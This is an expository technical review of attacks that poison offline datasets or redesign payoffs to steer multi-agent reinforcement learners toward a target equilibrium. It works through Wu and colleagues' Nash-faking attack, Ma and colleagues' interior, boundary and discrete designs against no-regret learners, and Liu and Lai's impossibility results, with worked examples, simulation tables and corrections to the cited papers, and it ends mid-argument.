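The attacker wants both agents to play action 2, but the dataset has no record of them doing so together. The most the attacker can do is lower every recorded reward to −b, so that the alternatives look bad. If the agents assume that any unrecorded joint action also gives −b, both actions seem to give −b against an opponent playing action 2, so action 2 can never be strictly better.

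An alternative missing from the dataset can cause the same problem. If agents assume that it would give a reward of b, the target can't beat it, because no recorded reward can be higher than b.

The proof shows only that some agents would defeat the attack. Others, such as agents who assume that an untried alternative gives a reward of −b, would make it easier, but an attacker who doesn't know what the agents assume about missing entries can't rely on this. The attacker can succeed with less coverage only by assuming more about the agents, in particular that they will all settle on the Nash equilibrium when there is only one.

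## Poisoning a dataset so that the target is the only Nash equilibrium

Wu and colleagues make this assumption for two-player zero-sum games in their paper on faking a Nash equilibrium. The attacker again edits recorded rewards, but each entry now holds a single number r. The row player receives r and the column player receives −r, so one edit changes what both players learn.

An obvious attack is to raise every reward recorded at the target to the maximum, b. Wu and colleagues say that this might work but would change the data more than necessary. In a zero-sum game it can't work, because the column player could then not do worse by switching.

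### When an attack succeeds

We can think of a game as a point in space, with one coordinate for each reward. The games in which the target is the only equilibrium form a set of points. In a zero-sum game, a strict pure-strategy equilibrium is also unique, so a game belongs to this set if the target's reward is strictly the highest in its column and strictly the lowest in its row.

The other set contains the plausible games. If agents put a confidence interval around each average, this set is a box centred on the averages that extends ρ in each direction. The attacker can be sure of success only if the whole box lies inside the first set. Otherwise an agent might solve a game with a different equilibrium. Editing rewards moves the box but doesn't shrink it, because its size depends on the number of entries.

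Suppose the target is Top and Left, ρ is 0.5, and the averages after an attack are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | Any reward |

The target is better by at least 1 in both comparisons. But the true rewards for (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) could both be 0.5, and then the column player would have no reason to prefer Left. To guarantee a margin of 1, the attacker has to raise the average for (Top, Right) to 2.

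In general, the averages R must satisfy:

- R(target) − ρ ≥ R(x, column's target action) + ρ + ι for each of the row player's other actions x
- R(target) + ρ ≤ R(row's target action, y) − ρ − ι for each of the column player's other actions y

The row player's worst case is when the target's reward is lowest, and the column player's is when it is highest, so the attacker has to check two corners of the box. Wu and colleagues write that one corner is enough, although their linear program correctly uses both. The main text also reverses the inequalities, which would mean that the row player wants low rewards.

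Minimising the total change is again a linear program. Wu and colleagues point out that any convex objective also keeps the problem manageable, and they give a limit on the number of edited entries as an example. That example works only if the attacker knows in advance which entries it can edit, because choosing the best ten entries out of a thousand, for instance, is not a convex problem.

In a Markov game, the attacker replaces R − ρ and R + ρ with the lower and upper bounds on Q values from the dominance attack. The appendix to *On Faking a Nash Equilibrium* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), another version of the paper, gives the full program but omits a minus sign in front of the dual expression for the worst plausible future. As printed, the program lets a solver make the lower bound arbitrarily large without editing any rewards.

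### Which agents the attack covers

For agents who use plain averages, ρ is 0 and the box is a single point.

More careful agents adjust the averages. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proposes an algorithm that builds two games from the same data. It subtracts a penalty from every estimate in the row player's game and adds the same penalty in the column player's game. Both adjustments are pessimistic, because the column player wants rewards to be low. Each player then plays its strategy from the equilibrium of its own game. Like ρ, the penalty shrinks as the number of matching entries grows.

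These two games are opposite corners of the box, so an attack that covers the whole box may do more than necessary. If every joint action in a one-shot game appears equally often, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out when they are compared. An attacker who knew this could treat the agents as if they used plain averages.

This shortcut fails for small datasets because the algorithm also limits estimates to the range of possible rewards. With two actions per player, rewards between 0 and 1 and a 5% error probability, the penalty stays above 1 until each joint action has 71 entries. With fewer entries, every estimate in the row player's game is 0, so no edit to the rewards can make one action look better than another.

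Cui and Du's algorithm also splits the dataset at random into as many parts as the game has steps, and uses a different part for each step, which removes the statistical dependence between steps. The attacker doesn't know which entries will go in which part, so ρ has to cover the likely difference between a part's average and the full average. The attacker could instead record the same reward in every entry for a given joint action. Any part with at least one of those entries would then give the same average, but this usually requires a larger total change.

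For Markov games, Wu and colleagues define both sets in terms of Q values and include tables of Q values that no real game could produce. The attack therefore covers agents that estimate Q values directly, without first estimating rewards and transitions.

The guarantee doesn't cover every newer algorithm. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With this penalty, an agent keeps some probability on every action that the reference policy uses. If the penalty has weight η and one action earns g more than another, the odds of choosing the better action over the other are e^(g/η) times what they are under the reference policy. With η = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, while a margin of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. An attacker facing such agents needs a large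 margin, and even then the agents will sometimes leave the target.

### Which joint actions must appear

The comparisons involve only the target's row and column, so the attacker needs data only on joint actions in which at least one player follows the target. If each player has A actions, there are 2A − 1 such joint actions at each state and step, while the dominance attack needs data on all A². With ten actions per player, that is 19 joint actions instead of 100.

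Agents learning from honest data need similar coverage, but around the true equilibrium. Cui and Du prove that agents can learn an equilibrium if the data cover everything that can happen when one player follows it and the other does anything at all. They also prove that no weaker condition is enough, using an example with one missing joint action:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
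| **Bottom** | Not recorded | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is Top and Left if the missing reward is 0, and Bottom and Right if it is 1. More data on the other three joint actions can't determine which reward is correct. Whatever strategies an algorithm chooses, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

The dataset has enough data for an attacker to make Top and Right the equilibrium, even though it isn't one in either game. With a margin of 0.01 and one entry per joint action, the attacker can raise the reward for Top and Left to 0.51 and lower the reward for Bottom and Right to 0.49, a total change of 0.52. So an attacker can fake an equilibrium even when the dataset is too sparse to reveal the true one.

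### Five rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the true equilibrium uses all three signs, so learning it from unpoisoned data requires entries for all nine joint actions. Wu and colleagues give the attacker a dataset that covers only five, with one entry each. The target is for both players to choose Rock, ι is 0.01, and the agents use plain averages.

| Row player | Column player | Original reward | Least-cost attack | Ready-made attack |
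|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock | Paper | −1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Scissors | Rock | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total change** | | | **2.02** | **4** |

The ready-made attack does not depend on the original rewards. It sets the recorded reward to 0 at the target, b in the rest of the target's row, and −b in the rest of its column, with b = 1 here. Both this attack and the least-cost attack change the same two rewards, but the least-cost attack changes them only enough to make Paper slightly worse than Rock against Rock.

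If the agents allow for uncertainty, the minimum total change to the rewards rises to 2(1 + ι + 2ρ). It reaches 4 when ρ is 0.495, and the ready-made attack then achieves this minimum. For any larger ρ, rewards between −1 and 1 can't guarantee the margin.

The dominance attack can't work on this dataset because four joint actions are missing. Even if all nine appeared once, making Rock dominant for both players would require changing the rewards by a total of at least 4.02. For example, Rock would need a higher reward than Scissors against Paper, where Rock loses and Scissors wins, so the attacker would have to close a gap of 2 for each player.

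After an attack that makes the smallest sufficient change to the dataset's rewards, two agents who both play Rock keep getting the reward of 0 that the data led them to expect. They would discover the deception only if one of them tried Paper.

### How much uncertainty the attacker can overcome

Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible in a game with H steps if

ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(4H)

for every state, step and joint action, provided that the dataset has the necessary coverage. The proof uses the ready-made attack. In the printed version, it also relies on ι being at most b/(2H − 1), which the theorem doesn't state.

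A direct calculation avoids this extra assumption and gives a weaker condition. After the ready-made attack, a row player that follows the target can expect at least −ρ per step, or −Hρ in total. If it deviates at the first step, it can expect at most −b + ρ for that step and ρ for each of the others, or −b + Hρ. The difference is b − 2Hρ, so the attack works if

ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(2H).

The same calculation applies to the column player, and deviations at later steps leave less time for uncertainty to build up. Uncertainty about transitions disappears from the calculation, as it did for dominance.

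In the ten-step example from the dominance attack, with b = 5, ι = 1, three states and two actions per player, ρ can be at most 0.2. By the same formula for ρ, the attacker needs about 19,500 entries for each relevant combination of state and joint action, while Wu and colleagues' condition would require about 78,000.

The linear program for dominance needed only 3,844, because it could edit the two agents' rewards separately and give each target action a lead of 2b. In a zero-sum dataset, the target's reward has to lie between the others, so the gaps on either side can't both exceed b. The Nash attack therefore needs the dataset to cover fewer joint actions, but with many more entries for each.

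### The cost comparison in matching pennies

Wu and colleagues' second experiment uses a noisy version of matching pennies. The recorded reward is a random number between 0 and 1 when the two players make the same choice, and between −1 and 0 when they make different choices. The attacker wants both players to choose Heads. Wu and colleagues also describe the game as a penalty kick in soccer, in which case the attacker might want to change how many goals are scored.

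| Average cost | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cost Nash attack | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| Ready-made attack | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
| Dominance attack | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

The paper doesn't define n, but it must be the number of entries per joint action, since the game always has two players. The average reward is about 0.5 when both choose Heads and −0.5 when only the row player does. To stop the column player from switching to Tails, the attacker has to reverse the order of these averages, which takes a total change of slightly more than n. The predicted totals are therefore about 1, 10 and 100, close to the reported figures.

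By the same reasoning, the ready-made attack should cost about 2.5n. The result for n = 100 fits this, but the result for n = 10 is 16.08, far below the expected 25, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The dominance attack seems to cost twice as much as the Nash attack, but this probably comes from how the experiment counts changes. In Wu and colleagues' dominance program, the two agents' rewards are separate numbers, and the cost includes changes to both. The Nash attack counts each entry once. Suppose the attacker raises the average for Heads against Tails from −0.5 to 0.51 and leaves everything else alone:

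| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| **Tails** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Heads is now dominant for both players, with a total reward change of 1.01n if each entry counts once. The smallest Nash attack requires the same total. Random variation in the averages can slightly increase the change needed for dominance, but not double it. Rock-paper-scissors is better evidence that a Nash attack can require less change, since the total there falls from 4.02 for dominance to 2.02 for Nash when both attacks count each entry once.

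Both experiments measure only the size of the edits. Wu and colleagues don't report training any agents on the poisoned data, so the evidence that agents would adopt the target comes from the proofs.

### Why mixed targets fail

In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses must have exactly the same expected payoff. The games that meet this condition for a given target form a flat surface with no volume in the space of all games. If the set of plausible games has any volume, it can't fit inside that surface, however the attacker moves it. Wu and colleagues conclude that in that case no attacker can make a mixed target the only equilibrium of every plausible game.

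In ordinary matching pennies, with rewards of 1 and −1, both players choose Heads half the time. If each reward could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the row player's equilibrium probability of choosing Heads could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. The attacker can get the agents close to the target mix, but can't guarantee that they will play it exactly.

Uncertainty about a single reward can rule out a mixed target, even though the set of plausible games is then a line with no volume. If only the reward for matching on Heads is uncertain, and its true value is 1 + e, the row player's equilibrium probability of choosing Heads is 2/(4 + e), which changes with e.

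Errors that raise or lower every reward equally are harmless because they preserve the ties. Mixed targets are therefore still possible against agents who use plain averages, and the attacker can choose those averages with Wu and colleagues' method for known games. Mixed targets are also possible in one-shot games against agents who add or subtract a penalty, as long as every joint action appears equally often and the penalties are too small for the cut-offs to matter.

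## Changing payoffs round by round against no-regret learners

When agents learn by playing, a designer can keep changing their payoffs as they learn, whereas an attacker who poisons a dataset has to finish before learning starts. Ma and colleagues study the first case for a one-shot game that n agents repeat for T rounds. The designer knows the original game and sets a payoff table before each round, and each agent sees only its own payoff.

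The agents are no-regret learners whose expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1 (1/2 for EXP3.P). The designer wants them to play the target profile in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a total change to payoffs that also grows more slowly than T. This total counts only payoff changes at the outcomes the agents actually reach, summed over all agents.

Payoffs in this section are losses, as in the mafia example, so lower numbers are better.

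### Leaving the target alone

A designer who pays agents for playing the target has to keep paying as long as they play it. For example, if the designer raises the prisoners' reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the designer has to pay the increase every time they both cooperate.

Ma and colleagues therefore leave the target profile's payoffs unchanged and alter the other cells so that each agent's target action becomes strictly dominant. Some of these changes can be large, but they apply only when an agent leaves the target, which is rare because the target actions are dominant.

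If the agents knew the new game, they could go straight to the target and the designer would pay nothing. This is a 0-implementation in the terms of Monderer and Tennenholtz, whose designer can only add money. Learning agents have to try other actions before they discover the target, so the designer pays while they explore.

### The interior design

The new losses must stay between the lowest and highest losses of the original game. The first of the three designs, the interior design, applies when every agent's loss at the target is at least some distance κ (kappa) from both ends of this range. Let d be the number of agents who play their target action in a given outcome, and let ℓ°_i be agent i's original loss at the target profile. Agent i's new loss is:

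- ℓ°_i − κ × (1 − d/n) if it plays its target action
- ℓ°_i + κ × d/n if it plays anything else

When everyone plays the target, d equals n and the loss is ℓ°_i, as before. Now suppose that k of the other agents play their target actions. Agent i loses ℓ°_i + κk/n by deviating. If it plays its target action, d rises to k + 1 and it loses ℓ°_i − κ × (1 − (k + 1)/n). The difference is

ι = κ × (1 − 1/n),

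which doesn't depend on k. The target action is therefore better by exactly ι, whatever the others do.

The formula depends on d so that a zero-sum game can stay zero-sum. In any outcome, d agents each lose κ(1 − d/n) less than at the target, and the other n − d agents each lose κd/n more. These amounts cancel, so the total loss is the same in every outcome.

A designer who doesn't need this property can use a simpler rule, under which agent i loses ℓ°_i if it plays its target action and ℓ°_i + κ if it deviates. The margin is then the full κ, and the target's loss can be anywhere in the range, including the bottom, as long as it is at least κ below the top.

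The formula uses only the original game's losses at the target, so it can weaken incentives that were already helpful. Ma and colleagues add an optional step, thresholding, to prevent this. The designer uses the lower of the formula's loss and the original loss when an agent plays its target action, and the higher of the two when it deviates. This keeps the margin at least ι and never makes the changes larger, but the game may no longer be zero-sum.

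The mafia boss's table comes from this version with κ = 1. The formula alone would cut the loss for joint informing from 4 to 2, but thresholding keeps it at 4.

### From regret to missed rounds

The guarantee follows from the margin in three steps.

1. Each deviation adds at least ι to an agent's regret, because the target action is best in every round. An agent's expected regret is therefore at least ι times the expected number of rounds in which it deviates.
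2. The agents miss the target profile only if at least one of them deviates. The expected number of missed rounds is therefore at most the sum of the agents' regrets divided by ι.
3. A missed round costs at most nD, where D is the width of the range of losses, and a round at the target costs nothing. The expected total cost is therefore at most nD/ι times the sum of the regrets.

Both bounds grow with the number of agents and as T^α, or as the square root of T for EXP3.P. The argument doesn't require the agents to use the same algorithm or their behaviour to converge, and the designer doesn't need to know α.

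The constants can be large, though. Ma and colleagues use a standard result that bounds the expected regret of EXP3.P with A actions by

D × (5.15 × √(T × A × ln A) + √(T × A / ln A)).

For the prisoners, A is 2 and D is 4, so each prisoner's regret is at most about 31√T. With a margin of 0.5 and two prisoners, they miss the target in at most about 124√T rounds. The simulated prisoners did much better than that:

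| Rounds | Upper bound on the share missed | Share missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No limit | 15% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 2% |
| 10,000,000 | 4% | 1% |

For this game, the bound says nothing about the first 15,000 rounds or so.

### Three volunteers, cell by cell

In the volunteer's dilemma, each agent decides whether to volunteer for something that benefits everyone. Volunteers have a loss of 0. If at least one agent volunteers, those who don't have a loss of −1 (a gain of 1). If nobody volunteers, everyone has a loss of 10. In each pure Nash equilibrium, exactly one agent volunteers. The designer wants every agent to volunteer.

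Ma and colleagues redesign the game for three agents. Losses lie between −1 and 10, and the target's loss is 0, so κ can be 1, which gives a margin of 2/3.

| Losses by number of other volunteers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteer, redesigned | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Don't volunteer, original | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Don't volunteer, redesigned | 10 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

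If an agent volunteers and both of the others do too, this is the target and the agent's loss stays at 0. If only one of the others volunteers, d is 2 and the loss is −(1 − 2/3), or −1/3. If neither does, d is 1 and the loss is −2/3. Thresholding changes none of these losses, since they are no higher than the original 0.

An agent that refuses while both others volunteer also faces d = 2, but the formula gives it a loss of 0 + 2/3, which replaces its original gain of 1. If only one other agent volunteers, the formula gives a loss of 1/3. If neither does, the formula gives 0, but thresholding keeps the original loss of 10 because it is higher.

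Volunteering is now better by 2/3 if anyone else volunteers and by 10⅔ if nobody does.

The cost of a round depends on how many agents volunteer:

| Volunteers | Change for each volunteer | Change for each free-rider | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 7/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 10/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the agents missed the target in 40% of rounds, and the average cost was 0.98 per round. That is about 2.45 per missed round, close to 7/3, which suggests a typical miss had a single free-rider.

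These costs measure the size of the changes, which can be quite different from what the designer spends. With one free-rider, the designer takes 5/3 from that player and gives 1/3 to each volunteer. If the losses are in money, the designer gains 1 overall, even though the design cost is 7/3.

The table also costs more than it needs to. The designer could leave every volunteer's loss at 0 and set the loss for free-riding on others to 2/3. The margin would still be 2/3, but a round with one free-rider would cost 5/3 instead of 7/3. Ma and colleagues prove how fast the cost grows, but they don't look for the table that achieves that growth at the lowest cost.

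When all three agents volunteer, as the designer wants, their losses add up to 0. When one volunteers and two free-ride, the total is −2, which is better. These numbers don't really support the paper's description of a benevolent designer improving social welfare. To justify the target, the designer would have to care about fairness or about some benefit from extra volunteers that the table leaves out.

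### When the target is an agent's worst outcome

The interior design makes other actions look worse than the target. That's impossible if the target already gives some agent the highest loss allowed. For example, if a designer wants the row player in rock-paper-scissors to choose Rock and the column player to choose Paper, the row player loses 1 every round. That is the highest loss allowed, so the designer can't make Paper or Scissors look worse than Rock.

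The designer must raise the row player's payoff at the target, and so must pay in rounds when both players comply. Any fixed increase would cost an amount proportional to T. A smaller increase costs less per round but gives the row player less reason to choose Rock.

Suppose the designer knows T and scales all the incentives by a fixed weight w. Agents whose regret is about √T can then miss the target about √T/w times, while the payments for compliance add up to about wT. A rough calculation gives w = T^(−1/4) as the best compromise, which makes both quantities about T^(3/4).

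Ma and colleagues' second design, the boundary design, achieves the same rate without knowing T by letting the weight fade over time. It mixes two tables:

- In the source game, the designer picks an artificial loss for each agent at the target, away from both ends of the range, and applies the interior design to it. The target is dominant with margin ι.
- In the destination game, every cell contains the original losses of the target profile, so it makes no difference what anyone does.

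The losses in round t are

w_t × source + (1 − w_t) × destination, with w_t = t^(α + ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 − α that the designer chooses. All of the incentive comes from the source game, so the margin in round t is ι × w_t. As the weight fades, the losses at the target return to their original values, and the designer pays less and less for compliance.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the artificial loss is 0 for both players and κ is 1. With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.3, the row player has the losses below, and the column player's losses are their negatives.

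| Outcome | Round 1 | Round 1,000 | Round 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock against Paper (the target) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Rock against anything else | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Another sign against Paper | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Another sign against anything else | 0 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

In the first round, choosing Rock reduces the row player's loss by 0.5. By round ten million, it reduces the loss by only 0.02, and the row player loses almost the full point whatever it does.

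The weight must not shrink too quickly. An agent that never plays its target action has regret of at least ι times the sum of the weights. If the weights shrank as fast as t^(α − 1), that sum would grow only as T^α, and the agent could ignore the target forever while still satisfying the regret assumption. The extra ε makes the sum grow as T^(α + ε), so the agent's regret would grow faster than the assumption allows.

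To see how often the agents can miss the target, note that the weight never falls below its final value, T^(α + ε − 1). Each deviation adds at least ι times this much to an agent's regret. Dividing a regret of order T^α by this amount leaves at most about T^(1 − ε) deviations. The total cost is then at most of order

T^(1 − ε) + T^(α + ε),

where the first term comes from missed rounds and the second from payments at the target. A larger ε brings more target play but larger payments. The two terms grow at the same rate when ε = (1 − α)/2, and the cost is then of order T^((1 + α)/2).

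For EXP3.P, this means ε = 1/4 and a rate of T^(3/4) for both missed rounds and cost. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while the interior design's √T is 1,000.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, apply the same two ideas to a single learner, with an attacker who doesn't know the original losses in advance. They prove that any attack that works on every learner whose regret grows no faster than T^α must sometimes have a cost of at least order T^α. The interior design's rate is therefore the best possible for an attacker who knows only this bound on the learner's regret. For extreme targets, the lowest achievable rate is still unknown, but it lies between T^α and T^((1 + α)/2).

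The analysis also shows that occasional rounds in which the target's loss is close to the maximum do little harm. If there are only τ such rounds out of T, the attacker's cost is at most about T^α + τ.

The boundary design can also change the game more than necessary. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it makes the target worse for the column player, who originally had the best possible loss of −1. This keeps the game zero-sum. A designer who doesn't need a zero-sum game could leave the column player's loss at −1 and raise its losses for choosing Rock or Scissors. Only the row player would then need an improvement at the target, which would halve the payments for compliance.

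### Drawing wins and losses at random

A loss of 0.62 has no obvious meaning in rock-paper-scissors, and a player who received one would probably get suspicious. The third design, the discrete design, replaces each loss with a lottery between the two extremes. An agent whose loss should be ℓ receives the highest loss with probability

(ℓ − lowest loss) / (highest loss − lowest loss)

and the lowest loss otherwise. For ℓ = 0.62, the player would hear that it had lost 81% of the time and that it had won 19% of the time. The average is still 0.62, so the target keeps the same margin in expectation.

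The lotteries can also reveal the designer's interference because no round ends in a tie. Each player's result is also drawn separately, so both can be told they lost the same round, which would look strange if they compared results. In a two-player game with losses of −1 and 1, the designer could avoid the second problem by making a single draw and giving the players opposite results.

The lottery has a more serious problem when the target isn't extreme. Joint silence gives each prisoner a loss of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The lottery would replace this with a loss of 5 a quarter of the time and a loss of 1 otherwise. The average loss would still be 2, but each prisoner's loss would change by 1.5 on average, so the designer would pay an average of 3 in every round of joint silence. The designer can avoid this by leaving the target cell out of the lottery, since its original loss is already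 a natural one.

With an extreme target, this problem goes away over time. By round ten million, the row player's loss at the target should be 0.96, so the lottery gives it the original loss of 1 about 98% of the time.

### What happened in the simulations

Ma and colleagues simulated four games with EXP3.P agents and averaged five trials for each number of rounds. The first three games used the interior design with thresholding.

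| Game | Measure | 10⁴ rounds | 10⁵ | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Target play | 60% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| | Cost per round | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Target play | 41% | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| | Cost per round | 9.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Target play | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| | Cost per round | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
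| Rock-paper-scissors, boundary design | Target play | 34% | 60% | 76% | 88% |
| | Cost per round | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, discrete design | Target play | 35% | 59% | 75% | 88% |
| | Cost per round | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.41 |

In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers share a pasture, and each grazes up to 15 sheep. Each sheep sells for √(30 − total number of sheep), because crowded sheep are poorly fed. In equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 and earns about 29.4. If both grazed 10, each would earn about 31.6, the most they can earn if they share equally. But if one farmer grazes 10, the other can earn about 34.4 by grazing 13.

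The designer's target is for each farmer to graze 10 sheep. Most of the 256 cells need no change, because the original losses already favour the target strongly enough. For example, the payoffs never change for a farmer who grazes six sheep or fewer. The designer mainly makes it more profitable to graze 10 when the other farmer doesn't, and less profitable to graze more than 10 when the other farmer shows restraint. This is a better example of benevolent redesign than the volunteer's dilemma, because the farmers' joint income rises by about 7%.

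The costs of different games aren't directly comparable, because losses span about 58 in the commons and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The growth rates fit the theory fairly well. In the volunteer's dilemma, the number of missed rounds rises from about 18,000 to 60,000 to 200,000 in the last three columns, a factor of roughly 3.3 each time, compared with 3.2 for growth proportional to √T. With ε = 0.3, the boundary design should miss the target in about 5 times as many rounds for every tenfold increase in T. In the simulations, the factor is about 6 at first and 5 in the last step.

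In the prisoner's dilemma, the costs also match the table. A round with a lone informer costs the boss 5, and any other round costs nothing. In the shortest simulations, the cost averaged about 4.7 per missed round, so nearly all of those rounds must have had a lone informer.

The discrete design, which restricts the losses to wins and defeats, performed almost as well as the boundary design, at least with agents that learn only from their own results.

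The total cost can keep growing even as the cost per round falls. In the volunteer's dilemma, it rises from about 9,800 over 10,000 rounds to about 500,000 over ten million. The time needed depends on how often the agents play. Trading programs might play 10,000 rounds in an afternoon, but people who met once a day would need 27 years, and three volunteers would still miss the target in 40% of those rounds.

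### Why the best rate of decay was off

In theory, the boundary design's cost grows most slowly when ε is 0.25. In the rock-paper-scissors simulations, the cost was lowest when ε was between 0.3 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues suspected that T was too small, so they ran more simulations with up to 10⁸ rounds and five values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4. The best value moved towards 0.25 as T grew. They expect it to reach exactly 0.25 for a large enough T, such as 10¹⁰.

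They are probably right about the cause, but 10¹⁰ rounds seems optimistic. The theoretical comparison uses only the exponents, and the term for missed rounds has a much larger constant factor. At ε = 0.3 and T = 10⁷, payments for compliance account for at most 0.10 of the 0.40 cost per round, and missed rounds account for the rest. Choosing a larger ε therefore lowers the total cost by reducing the number of missed rounds.

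We can estimate how long this lasts by writing the total cost as roughly

K × T^(1 − ε) + 2 × T^(1/2 + ε) / (1/2 + ε),

where K is the constant for missed rounds. The 2 is there because both players' losses at the target change by w_t. The simulation results at ε = 0.3 imply that K is about 40. The cost is then lowest near ε = 0.34 for T = 10⁷, which agrees with the simulations. For T = 10¹⁰ the best value is still about 0.31, because its distance from 0.25 shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T. A designer with a realistic number of rounds should therefore choose ε somewhat above the theoretical value.

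Ma and Zhou tested a single learner with ε = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and the cost was lowest at 0.25. This seems to confirm the theory, though with only three values tested, the true minimum could well have been at 0.3. The results show the trade-off clearly. The target had the maximum loss in every round, and after a million rounds the learner had chosen it 92.4% of the time with ε = 0.25 and 98.1% of the time with ε = 0.4.

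### Better learners are cheaper to steer

The designer's bounds depend on the agents' regret, so agents who learn faster are easier to steer. The square-root regret rate comes from EXP3.P, which is designed for the worst case, but the interior design creates a game that is far from the worst case.

*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm called Tsallis-INF. Each player sees only its own noisy payoff, much as in game redesign. If both players use the algorithm and the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, their regret grows only as log T. The interior design turns a zero-sum game into this kind of game. Dividing the regret by the margin, as before, shows that the missed rounds and the designer's cost also grow as log T. The players' current strategies, not just their averages, converge to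 the target.

The same should hold for more agents and for games that aren't zero-sum. Under the interior design without thresholding, an agent's losses vary with the others' behaviour, but the gap between its target action and every alternative is always ι. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) calls this setting, where the expected gaps stay fixed, a stochastically constrained adversarial regime. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) proves that the algorithm's regret grows logarithmically in this regime and no faster than √T in the worst case.

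Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14, so the savings could be large, although the constants differ. Ma and colleagues simulated only EXP3.P agents. The argument also doesn't extend to the boundary design, because the gap there shrinks from round to round.

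## Attackers with less knowledge or access

The designer in Ma and colleagues' paper knows the game and can give every agent a new loss in every round. Many attackers would have less knowledge or control. They might not know the game, might have to keep rewards within the usual range, or might be unable to change rewards at all.

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guanlin Liu and Lifeng Lai study attackers with less knowledge or access in Markov games. Their attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can change rewards, override actions or do both. The agents don't know that the attacker exists.

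### Attack loss and attack cost

The n agents play K episodes of H steps each, so T = K × H steps in total, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai measure an attack with two totals:

- The attack loss is the number of times an agent chooses something other than its target action, added up over agents, steps and episodes.
- The attack cost is the number of actions the attacker overrides plus the total change to rewards.

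The loss depends on what the agents choose, not on what the attacker substitutes for it. An attack is successful if its loss grows more slowly than T, and efficient if its cost does too. An efficient attacker can therefore interfere very little when the agents follow the target, as in one-shot games.

Learning algorithms find only approximate equilibria, so making the target the only Nash equilibrium isn't quite enough. Liu and Lai also require that no policy that always avoids the target is within ε of being a coarse correlated equilibrium.

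### When changing actions is not enough

Their first impossibility theorem is about an attacker who can override actions but not rewards. The proof uses a one-shot game in which both agents always receive the same reward:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect. It can replace one outcome with another by overriding actions, but every outcome pays at least 0.1. If joint defection keeps its reward of 0.1, the attacker can't make any other outcome pay less.

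The attacker's only option is to make joint defection look better by sometimes telling the environment that the agents cooperated. To give defection a lead of 0.05, the attacker must do this in about 5.6% of the rounds in which both agents defect. It overrides two actions each time, so if both agents defect in every one of a million rounds, it makes about 111,000 overrides. The number of overrides is proportional to the number of rounds, T.

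The theorem covers only attacks that follow the same rule in every episode. Against agents such as EXP3.P, whose regret guarantee also holds when payoffs change, an attacker could use weights w_t that shrink over time, like those in Ma and colleagues' boundary design. If k agents defect in round t, the attacker could turn the outcome into joint cooperation with probability w_t × k/2, and into joint defection otherwise. Each agent would then earn 0.45 × w_t more by defecting, whatever the other agent did. With the right weights, both the loss and the cost would grow only as T^(3/4).

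### When changing rewards is not enough

An attacker who can set any reward can always succeed, for example by replacing the reward for every deviation with −H. But a reward of −H is easy to spot in a game whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second theorem shows that some targets cannot be achieved if the new average rewards must stay in that range.

The counterexample has two steps, and the agents again receive identical rewards. In the first step, joint defection gives each agent a reward of 0.2 and leads to a bad state 90% of the time and a good state 10% of the time. Any other joint action reverses these odds. In the second step, joint defection gives each agent 0.1 in the bad state and 0.9 in the good one. The attacker wants the agents to defect everywhere.

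An agent who follows the target can expect

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38.

Suppose one agent cooperates in the first step and then returns to the target. The attacker can cut its first reward to 0, but no further. The agent can still expect

0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

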